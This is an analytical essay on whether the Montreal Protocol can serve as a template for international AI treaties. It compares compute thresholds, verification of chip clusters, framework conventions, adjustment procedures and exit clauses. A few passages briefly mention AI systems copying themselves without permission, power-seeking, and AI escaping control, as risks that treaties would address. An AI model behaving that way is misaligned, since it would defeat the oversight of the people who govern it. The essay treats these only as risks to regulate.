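If countries have made many attempts, a campaigner who searches history for a success will almost surely find one, whether each attempt had a 5% or a 50% chance. Finding one rules out a chance of zero but barely helps to tell 5% from 50%. A longer list of successes has the same weakness unless it also counts the failures. Eight successes would be very encouraging if there had been ten attempts, but not if there had been four hundred.

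Many treaties have failed. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises their synthesis of 224 studies of treaties' effects. They found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org, uses this research to present the ozone treaty as a notable exception among environmental agreements. The article describes the research as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist, and researchers have studied only a small fraction of them.

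This result may be too pessimistic for the ozone treaty. Poirier and Hoffman note that some treaties look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously. They also found that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions, were the only design choice that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The ozone treaty restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, so the average environmental treaty may be the wrong comparison. Its success supports an AI treaty only if the AI treaty would also be enforced, which can't be shown by listing precedents.

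Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralising AI governance, thinks the historical record also misleads people by making restraint look rarer than it is. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people remember the weapons that states built and the arms control that failed, but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. States considered or started some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built.

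Maas's examples are a fair reply to the belief that technology can't be restrained, but they are weaker evidence that countries can cooperate, since many were decisions that one government made alone, often because of cost or infighting. It can also be hard to tell whether a government held back or found that the technology would not work. Maas adds that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier, such as a long development period with no profitable uses along the way.

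Harris also points to experts who were too pessimistic. The Center for Humane Technology's 2026 podcast episode *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* opens with Robert Oppenheimer's remark in 1965 that it was twenty years too late to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Five countries had them then and nine have them now, so the spread wasn't stopped, but the outcome is much better than his remark suggests. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a guest on the episode, recalled that physicists once doubted whether instruments could tell an underground test from an earthquake. That doubt, which was wrong, held up a test ban for years.

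To people who think AI resembles the failures more than the successes, PauseAI replies first that everything that ever happened "had a first time". That is true, but things that never happen also lack a precedent, and if a treaty needs no precedent, the list of eight adds little support. Its second, stronger reply is that even an improbable pause is worth attempting when the danger is great enough and nobody has a better plan. On this view, a 5% chance may be enough. The dispute is then about what else campaigners and diplomats could do with their time, and Poirier and Hoffman warn that negotiating a treaty can draw attention away from more useful measures.

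A better way to estimate the odds is to compare crises that led to agreements with crises that did not, as the newsletter The Option Space did for several cases often cited in discussions of AI. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania frightened the public but harmed no other country, and no treaty followed. After Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in 1986, governments agreed on two conventions within five months, largely because the IAEA already existed and could draft them. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

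From these cases the newsletter drew five conditions: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a solution ready to use. According to the newsletter, ozone met all five by 1987, though the effort could have failed at several earlier points. Solomon disputes part of this account, calling it a myth that companies had substitutes ready. With so few cases, the comparison can't show which of the five conditions were essential. But unlike PauseAI's list, it includes failures, and on the basis of it the newsletter expressed doubt that an AI disaster would readily produce a treaty unless governments had prepared beforehand.

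Harris could accept that the odds are low, because the argument about inevitability is that people's beliefs help determine those odds. Whether that is right depends on what each government wants. Suppose a government assigns a value of 10 to everyone stopping, 0 to stopping alone, and 4 to racing regardless of what the others do. If it believes there is a probability p that the others will stop, stopping has an expected value of 10p, so it should stop if p is above 0.4. A precedent that raised p from 0.3 to 0.5 would change its decision from racing to stopping.

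Now suppose that racing while the others stop is worth 12, because the winner gains a lasting military or commercial lead. Racing is then the better choice whether the others stop (12 against 10) or race (4 against 0), so a government would race even if it trusted the others to stop. It would need a penalty, a payment or a different view of the danger to change its decision.

Harris and Scher both describe the first situation. Scher argues that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that accepts this argument has little to gain from building superintelligence first, but one that doubts it may decide to race. Much of the disagreement over the ozone precedent is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which the history of CFCs cannot settle.

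The leading companies have lately talked as if they were in the first situation. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, the other guest on the 2026 podcast, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they supported having the option of a coordinated slowdown, but that none had yet made a commitment.

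## The treaty as a model for binding limits on AI

The strictest proposals that cite the ozone treaty would have states promise one another to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from building AI past a certain point. This would take the decision about slowing down away from companies, which can support the option of a slowdown and still decide not to slow down.

These proposals set their limits by compute, the computing power used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The three drafts that name a figure would all ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The first was GPT-4, which went on sale in 2023 and used more than ten times the proposed limit.

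### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

In their 2023 paper *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose allowing advanced AI research only in a single secure laboratory that member states run together. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, to block larger runs, and would check that other members were doing the same. According to the paper, this would require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs.

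That seems optimistic for the largest developers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to enforce the ban on itself. The paper's longer-term plan, in which members keep a directory of AI chips and control the supply of new ones, deals with this better.

The ozone treaty appears only in the paper's conclusion, in a passage on how the world gave up CFCs for "the safer HFC technology". The paper takes from it the idea of replacing a dangerous technology with a safer one. Researchers at the joint laboratory would start by matching the abilities of existing models, using designs that they could understand and keep within limits. They would build something more capable only after proving those designs safe. The new designs would be the equivalent of HFCs. The paper does not borrow the treaty's baselines, annual totals or dates.

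HFCs are an awkward example because they cause warming. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the switch to HFCs as trading an acute crisis for a contribution to a chronic one. The paper isn't wrong, since HFCs were still safer for the ozone layer, but it leaves out the warming, which should most interest someone planning a substitute.

The paper describes a similar danger in its own plan. If the laboratory found a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller opaque model, that would look like progress on safety, since there would be less to misunderstand. But anyone who obtained the method could use it to make the largest models far more capable. The paper therefore proposes that the laboratory vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

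It also concedes that there is little evidence yet that the safer designs work, and that they could not compete with today's methods given more compute. A footnote compares them to unleaded petrol, which was also less competitive than leaded petrol at first and replaced it partly because governments restricted leaded fuel. The comparison is reasonable, except that unleaded petrol already existed when governments acted.

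### Compute in the place of CFCs

In *The Architecture of the Threshold* (2026), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baxter (alexbaxter1) argues that a treaty needs a "tangible lever" for monitoring, that measuring CFC production provided one in the 1980s, and that the supply of advanced chips could provide one now. It is hard to see what goes on inside an AI model, but the hardware is physical, expensive and made in few places.

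Baxter's treaty would set international standards for large computing clusters and put "a verifiable ceiling" on the scale of training runs. The essay gives no figure for the ceiling and names no body to check compliance. Baxter acknowledges that governments could hide clusters or refuse to take part, and says any workable treaty has to deal with enforcement directly.

Compute is comparable to CFCs up to a point, because in both cases a government can count what a small number of factories produce instead of tracking millions of users. The ozone treaty's formula for consumption would work for chips with hardly any change. But Baxter's ceiling applies to training runs, and a count of chips doesn't show how they were used. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same harm to the ozone layer whether it leaks from a refrigerator or a spray can, while the same thousand chips might be used to forecast the weather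 for a year or to train a prohibited model.

Chips also last for years, and their owners can use them repeatedly. The ozone treaty could limit new production and leave existing refrigerators alone, because the gas inside them could escape only once. An AI treaty that limited only new chips would leave developers with the chips they already had, which are enough to train models far above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to find those chips and monitor how people used them, and the ozone treaty offers little guidance on either.

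### Two drafts that rest on weapons treaties

The authors with the most detailed inspection plans took them from arms control. Miotti's compute-cap treaty draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements and on another group's proposed AI treaty, but it takes nothing from the Montreal Protocol.

Miotti's draft would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments, for systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. It would also ban human-level AI regardless of the compute used. Governments would report where their large concentrations of chips were and negotiate a protocol for outside inspectors. A permanent agency would come later and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

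The ban covers possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would take GPT-4 and most of its successors off the market, so PauseAI's argument that a pause takes nothing away from existing users would not apply to it.

MIRI's agreement is more lenient about existing models and much stricter about new ones. People could keep using the AI they have. MIRI sets three thresholds for training:

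- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it, with the code and data, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Nobody could do more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, meaning further training of a model that already exists.
- Nobody could do any training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The United States and China would at first govern the agreement by unanimous decision. A technical body under them would monitor the permitted runs and could pause one if its findings were alarming. The body could also revise the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change them for up to thirty days without asking the two governments.

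The agreement also limits clusters of chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the limit is meant to make a large illegal run too slow to be worth trying. The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. If 16 of them run at half their rated speed, they perform

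16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of the largest legal size would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit on cluster size works for new models. It would need only about five months to reach the 10²³ limit on post-training, and about 15 days to reach the 10²² level at which its owner should have asked for permission. The agreement would have to rely on informers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections to catch these smaller violations.

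Nearly all of this comes from nuclear and chemical weapons control. MIRI took the opening promise from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the gathering of chips into declared sites from the US-Soviet START I treaty, and the monitoring of chip factories from nuclear inspections and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The summary lists precedents as far back as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 but does not include the Montreal Protocol.

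Weapons treaties are a sensible model for verifying limits on AI. The Montreal Protocol relies largely on governments to report their own figures, which is tolerable when a country that cheats gains only some refrigerant. MIRI assumes that the United States and China will not take each other's word about superintelligence, and the nuclear powers have decades of experience inspecting rivals they don't trust.

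### How a phase-down differs from a ban on large runs

All these proposals limit the size of a single training run. The Montreal Protocol froze each country's yearly CFC total and then cut it to 80% and 50% on fixed dates. The two methods would have very different effects if applied to AI.

A hypothetical country uses 100 units of training compute in the baseline year: 40 on one large run, 10 on each of three medium runs, and 1 on each of thirty small runs. It could face either a reduction timetable like the Montreal Protocol's or a ban on any run above 20 units.

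| Rule | Yearly total allowed | Largest run allowed | What the country has to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 100 | Nothing |
| First cut | 80 | 80 | Any 20 units |
| Second cut | 50 | 50 | Any 50 units |
| Ban on runs above 20 units | No limit | 20 | The 40-unit run |

Under the timetable, the country could meet its first cut by cancelling twenty small runs, perhaps at universities. At the second cut, it could keep the 40-unit run and one medium run and cancel everything else, or it could put all 50 units into one run and train a larger model than it had in the baseline year. Either way, the phase-down would halve total compute without slowing the most advanced AI.

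The ban would stop the 40-unit run immediately. But it would not affect the other 60 units, and the country could still do a hundred runs of 20 units each if it had the chips.

The ozone treaty's approach suits cumulative harm. The ozone layer responds to total emissions, so it makes sense to cut the total and let each country decide where. People who want to ban superintelligence are afraid of a single system that nobody can control, and cancelling small projects elsewhere does nothing to prevent that. Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. In that comparison, the danger depends on how far any one car goes, not on the total distance all the cars drive.

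A yearly total could make sense for other worries about AI, such as its electricity use, and it could also be a useful second limit. The Washington Naval Treaty, which is on MIRI's list, capped the total tonnage of each navy's largest warships and also limited each of those ships to 35,000 tons. A total for AI would stop a country from accumulating idle computing power that it could use for a forbidden run as soon as it left the treaty.

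None of these authors asks for scheduled cuts. Baxter describes only a ceiling. The MAGIC paper proposes lowering its threshold over time but gives no dates or amounts. Miotti would have governments review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva, and MIRI would leave revisions to the technical body. The quota on chip production in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is the closest to an ozone-style limit.

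Governments lowered the CFC ceilings to reduce the harm. When these authors want an AI threshold to fall, it is to keep the harm from growing as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Suppose that the threshold is 20 units of compute and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After one year, a legal 20-unit run would produce a model as capable as one that had needed a banned 40-unit run. To keep the same limit on ability, the threshold would have to drop to 10 units in the first year and 5 in the second.

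The original ozone timetable would be hopeless under these conditions. It took nine years, from 1989 to 1998, to get from the freeze to the 50% cut. Nine halvings multiply the value of each unit by 2⁹, or 512, so the 50 units allowed at the end would do the work of

50 × 512 = 25,600

units at the start. Real progress may be slower or faster than this. But a tonne of CFC-11 was no more destructive in 1998 than in 1989, and so the treaty could give each chemical a fixed weight and leave it there.

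### Why proponents think compute can be monitored

The case for monitoring starts with the small number of factories that make AI chips. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti points out that the American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips and that TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher guessed that about three factories make the central component of every such chip. Inspectors at those factories could record everything that leaves. CFC production was also concentrated, but less so.

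Much of this depends on Taiwan, which is not a UN member and could not easily join a treaty that China helps to run. The annotated draft suggests copying Taiwan's existing three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA, which lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which followed the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates through free satellite images. Few organisations can afford the hardware. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim, whom the MAGIC paper quotes, estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably around 30, could gather enough of it for a leading model.

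Finding the chips is the easier half. Inspectors also have to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one, which the agreement would allow. Scher described three ways to do it, all at an early stage of research:

- The chips could report on their own work. The difficulty is that a government trying to cheat would own the chips and could tamper with them.
- Inspectors could slow down the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model, so slow connections make training very inefficient. Answering users' questions needs little such traffic and could continue.
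- The owner could hand over a record of the work, and inspectors could repeat a small sample on other machines to see whether the results match.

The second method would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections, so MIRI would restrict research on such training. Scher's worry about small hidden data centres also seems justified. An ordinary government probably could not secretly train a model the size of today's leading ones, but it might well hide a few hundred chips.

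### The objection that better algorithms need less compute

Critics argue that a compute limit becomes less useful every year because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Proponents mostly agree. The MAGIC paper cites 2020 OpenAI research suggesting that algorithmic gains might outpace hardware gains, and says that a compute threshold may eventually become unworkable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that models trained at its 10²⁴ limit will be more capable when the agreement takes effect than models trained with that much compute are today, "potentially much more". Miotti accepts that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink until nobody can monitor them, and treats this as a reason to hurry.

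It is a reason to hurry only if a treaty would help keep the resources from shrinking. Otherwise governments would go through a very difficult negotiation for a few years of protection. That might still be worth having if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but it would be worth less than a permanent ban.

Lowering the threshold, as Miotti and the MAGIC paper propose, works for a while. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold every two years, the ban would have to cover runs of 10²² FLOP four years after the treaty takes effect. A cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI says is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, can complete such a run in roughly two weeks. Inspectors would then have to watch every such laboratory in the world instead of only a few large sites.

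MIRI's proposed agreement would therefore prohibit or closely supervise research on more efficient chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that greatly reduce the compute a powerful model needs. Researchers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The precedent is the nuclear secrecy rule Scher cited, from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

If the restrictions worked, they would solve the problem of the falling threshold, but they are much harder to check than limits on data centres, because a new algorithm may begin as an idea on a whiteboard. They also go against the spirit of the ozone precedent, since the Montreal Protocol never restricted what chemists could study and depended on companies doing more research to find substitutes. An AI treaty on MIRI's lines would have to hold back much of the field it regulates.

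### The campaign for a ban in late 2026

The demand for a ban now has broad support outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In September 2025 a separate appeal asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. An essay on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes these as bans on certain uses, such as mass surveillance, and on certain behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. With less than a month to go, governments do not appear close to such an agreement.

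Ozone plays only a small part in the campaign. When Time magazine published Miotti's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), a picture caption presented the ozone hole as an existential threat that ended when the world "quickly came together". The caption overstates the speed, since the protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning. Miotti's June 2026 article relies on nuclear arms control instead and proposes a "trust but verify" system. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which Miotti published in Time that September, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

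On 23 September, the day that article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. The ban would be permanent, and a new cabinet department would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

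Reason's objection shows why the treaty drafts use compute. A list of traits describes what people fear, but lawyers and engineers can argue for years over whether a system has them. The term "power-seeking" in the red-lines essay has the same problem, since it could describe any program that requests more memory. A threshold based on the number of operations is much easier to apply, although it is a weaker measure of the danger and becomes outdated.

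Britain has a similar campaign. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) treats the two countries' bills as part of one movement. More than 70 British lawmakers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reports that the government replied that this was not the right approach. A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI argues that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states.

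Starting with national bans is one of the better parallels with ozone, whether or not campaigners intend it. The US ban on most CFC sprays came nine years before the protocol, and the MAGIC paper also expected a treaty to grow out of national moratoria. But the first ban has to come from a country with a large role in the industry. The United States was the largest market for CFCs, whereas a British ban would leave most frontier AI companies free to continue.

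Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) describes the opening week of the United Nations General Assembly in September. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for its "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better reporting of incidents. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the talk of control and pacing but wanted to go further, with licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous work, including work on AI that improves itself, though he did not propose a ceiling on compute.

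President Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His tone has varied since. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bloomberg then quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

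Chinese officials have been more open about the danger. In November 2026, the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But an essay in a party journal is not a negotiating position, and neither government appears to have proposed a limit on training.

A ban would not last long without both the United States and China. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

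## The treaty as a model for rules that start weak and tighten

Some lawyers and policy researchers favour an AI treaty that follows the sequence of the ozone negotiations. Governments would first agree on aims and procedures in what lawyers call a framework convention, then add a protocol with modest limits, and tighten the limits as evidence comes in. The framework convention is attractive because a government can join while it is still unsure how large the danger is. A treaty that opened with a ban would need the United States and China to agree on strict limits at the outset.

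*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) relates this to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. If governments rush a single detailed treaty, they could be stuck with its mistakes for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend. A two-stage treaty lets them adopt a treaty now and settle the details later.

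### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone rules started weak because of disagreement, not by design. According to the Stimson Center, a UN working group began drafting a convention in January 1982, could not agree on its substance, and settled for a framework. That framework became the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which set general duties but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

A few officials made sure that a protocol would follow the convention. The Toronto Group, with members from Canada, the United States and four Nordic countries, proposed that governments adopt, alongside the convention, a resolution calling for negotiations on a protocol. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then insisted that governments would sign one in the autumn of 1987, and put forward his own proposals after private talks with the most difficult delegations. It also helped that British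 scientists, working independently of the new treaty, happened to report the ozone hole two months after the Vienna conference.

Governments signed the protocol before the convention was in force. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) took effect on 22 September 1988, a year after the protocol was signed, and the protocol took effect just over three months later. Villalobos and Maas round this gap up to four months and compare it with the climate treaties. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The biodiversity convention's two best-known protocols took effect 10 and 21 years after that convention.

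This comparison makes the ozone treaty look faster than it was, because countries were slow to ratify the Vienna Convention, which made the gap between the framework and binding limits look shorter. Measured from adoption to adoption, the ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from a framework to binding limits, while the climate negotiators took about five and a half to get to Kyoto. The ozone negotiators were still roughly twice as fast, which is impressive, but much less so than the first comparison suggests.

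### Adjustments and amendments

After 1987 the parties could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by adjustment, but they needed an amendment to add a chemical or rewrite other rules.

Under the adjustment procedure on UNEP's *Article 2* page, the secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. An adopted adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

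An amendment also needs a two-thirds vote, but governments must then ratify it, and it binds only those that do. By default, according to UNEP's *Article 9* page, two-thirds of the parties must ratify an amendment before it takes effect for anyone. The parties have avoided this by writing a lower figure, usually twenty ratifications, into the amendments themselves, but amendments have still been much slower.

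| Meeting | Adjustments took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 8 months | None adopted |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |

The later dates for adjustments are in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and two UN notices to governments, *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) and *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997). UNEP's *Decision II/16*, from the parties' 1990 meeting, recommended reviewing the amendment procedure to speed it up, but the convention still requires amendments to be ratified.

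The voting rule for adjustments protects both developing and developed countries. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 140 developing and 40 developed countries vote, a proposal needs at least 120 votes, including at least 71 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. The developing countries have enough votes to reach 120 by themselves, but they cannot impose a cut that most developed countries oppose.

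The original rule, in the 1987 text that UNEP also publishes, gave more power to the big users of CFCs by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States accounted for about a third of world consumption, so it could have blocked a proposal with allies that consumed another sixth or so. The parties replaced this rule in London. They appear to have agreed on every adjustment by consensus, so the vote has mattered mainly because a government that objected alone knew that the others could outvote it.

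An AI treaty would need an equally careful voting rule. The United States could probably block any tightening by itself if votes depended on computing power. But giving every country one vote could let countries with no frontier developers set the limits for the two countries that have most of those developers.

The two procedures also affect what negotiators should put in the first text. The 1987 protocol only froze halons, but because it listed them, the parties could later phase them out by adjustment. It did not list HFCs, so limiting them required the Kigali Amendment, which some parties have still not ratified. Similarly, members of an AI treaty could lower a compute threshold for training by adjustment. But if developers found they could get the same gains by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, a treaty that covered only training would need an amendment. It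 would be better to list both uses of compute from the start, even with a generous limit on one.

### A framework convention for AI

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper from CIGI, is the most detailed plan for AI rules that follow the same sequence as the ozone treaties. It never mentions ozone, so it is not a call for a Montreal Protocol for AI. Its examples of framework treaties are the UN conventions on climate change and on organised crime, and it lists nuclear energy, aviation and finance among the fields that could serve as partial models.

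The convention's overall aim would be "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. The CIGI paper sets three objectives under that aim: to share the benefits of AI worldwide, to reduce its global risks, and to make decisions about its future in a way that represents everyone affected. The convention would create little more than a regular conference of its members and would leave the rest to protocols. The paper sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military uses.

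The first would be a protocol on global public safety and security, because the harm could be catastrophic and could come within a few years. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with a negligible global risk would need no international rules.
- Systems with a manageable risk would need a licence. National authorities could issue it, but under common standards that might include outside safety tests and protection against theft.
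- Systems with a higher but still tolerable risk could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Systems with an unacceptable risk would be forbidden everywhere until better safety methods existed.

The paper suggests that governments look at other industries when they decide how much risk to accept. For example, nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe damage to the reactor core below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI model nearly that well. The paper describes the methods for estimating it as being in their infancy, and recommends relying on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

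A scientific commission would update the risk ratings, and a council would decide on the tiers and on amendments to the protocol. A type of model could therefore move from the licensed tier to the forbidden one without a new treaty, much as an ozone adjustment changes a ceiling. But the paper does not specify how the council would vote or whether its decisions would bind a government that voted against them. The ozone procedure worked because of its rules on these two points, and the United States and China would probably argue about them the most.

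The first protocol would not necessarily be weak, either. If AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, few systems would face more than national rules. If AI advanced quickly and researchers did not learn to control it, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could. The rules could loosen as well as tighten, depending on the ratings. Under the paper's proposal, a core group of states could start and bring in the rest later, roughly as happened with ozone.

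One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) calls it an imperfect but solid foundation, and a rare case of cooperation on AI with concrete results. Villalobos and Maas are more critical. They object that it pays little attention to the most advanced models and makes exceptions for private companies, national security and defence. States that had little part in the negotiations may also stay out. With these gaps, the convention could hardly grow into limits on frontier AI without extensive new negotiation.

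### The call for an AI Paris Agreement

Other writers would let each country set its own commitments. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argued for this in August 2026 in the article that Pearls and Irritations republished. She values the flexibility of the Paris climate agreement's voluntary commitments, its regular updates, and the pressure its members put on one another.

The climate talks give this view some support. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* contrasts Paris with Kyoto, where governments negotiated binding targets. This approach probably discouraged some of them, including the United States, from taking part. Under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target, and more than 190 parties have joined.

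Critics reply that the pledges attract so many countries because they require so little. The Harvard International Review explains that a government has to submit a target but not to meet it. It can promise little and rely on others' efforts, and those others may be reluctant to complain because they have missed their own targets. Even the duty to submit a target is hard to enforce. New targets were due in February 2025, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by September. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, points out that this "meager pact" took 21 years of conferences to produce, and wants governments to start discussing binding agreements on AI now, so that a draft is ready when they need one.

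Palacio's plan is stricter than its name suggests. It includes mandatory incident reports, independent testing of dangerous systems, and political bodies that can impose consequences on members that ignore their commitments. Palacio takes these measures from nuclear control because the United States and China don't trust each other. They would make the plan closer to the ozone treaty than to the Paris Agreement.

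Whether pledges are good enough depends on whether the harm is cumulative. If ten countries emit equal amounts of a gas and nine of them halve their emissions, the total falls by 45%, compared with 50% if all ten did. But if the danger is a single uncontrollable AI system, one reckless country could be almost as dangerous as ten, even if the other nine are careful.

The ozone treaty also shows that common limits need not keep countries away, since all 198 parties accepted them. Perlo recalls that the Kyoto Protocol required no cuts from China, as a developing country, which gave American politicians a reason to reject it. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because it required cuts from developing countries too, after giving them ten more years. It also used payments and trade penalties to bring them in, so common limits alone do not explain why everyone joined.

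### Leaving and loosening a treaty

A government that lets other countries tighten its limits will want to know how it can leave. The ozone protocol's exit rule, on UNEP's *Article 19* page, requires a four-year wait and a year's notice, so no founding member could have left before 1994. By then the adjustments from both London and Copenhagen had taken effect. A government that disliked them still had to comply until it could leave, and by then it had probably paid for much of the change.

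The wording of the exit clause cannot be the main reason no country has left the Montreal Protocol. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, notes that the Paris Agreement has nearly the same clause, with a three-year wait instead of four. The United States has withdrawn from that agreement twice. In an online discussion of lessons from climate policy, Josephine Schwab argues that an AI treaty should penalize leaving. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with outsiders, and the Paris Agreement has nothing similar.

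Finke mainly examines how a treaty limiting training compute should loosen or end. In most proposals the limits are meant to be temporary, but few explain what would have to happen before they are loosened or lifted. Finke looked at the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none that lists the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

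The 1987 ozone text came closer than Finke's survey suggests, because the parties could vote to cancel its last cut based on the expert assessments. Tightening the limits was easier than cancelling the cut, since it needed the support of parties with half of consumption rather than two-thirds. The parties never used the clause and dropped it when they rewrote the timetable in 1990.

Finke borrows a method from the Vienna Convention on ozone, which left the hardest question for later. In 1985 governments agreed to do research and put off setting limits. Finke would apply limits from the first day and put off the terms for relaxing them, because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. A new organisation would have five years to propose those terms, which would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes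 control. If the members could not agree on the terms, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

Finke's exit rule is much looser than the ozone treaty's. A member could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty suddenly getting enough chips to catch up, and chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

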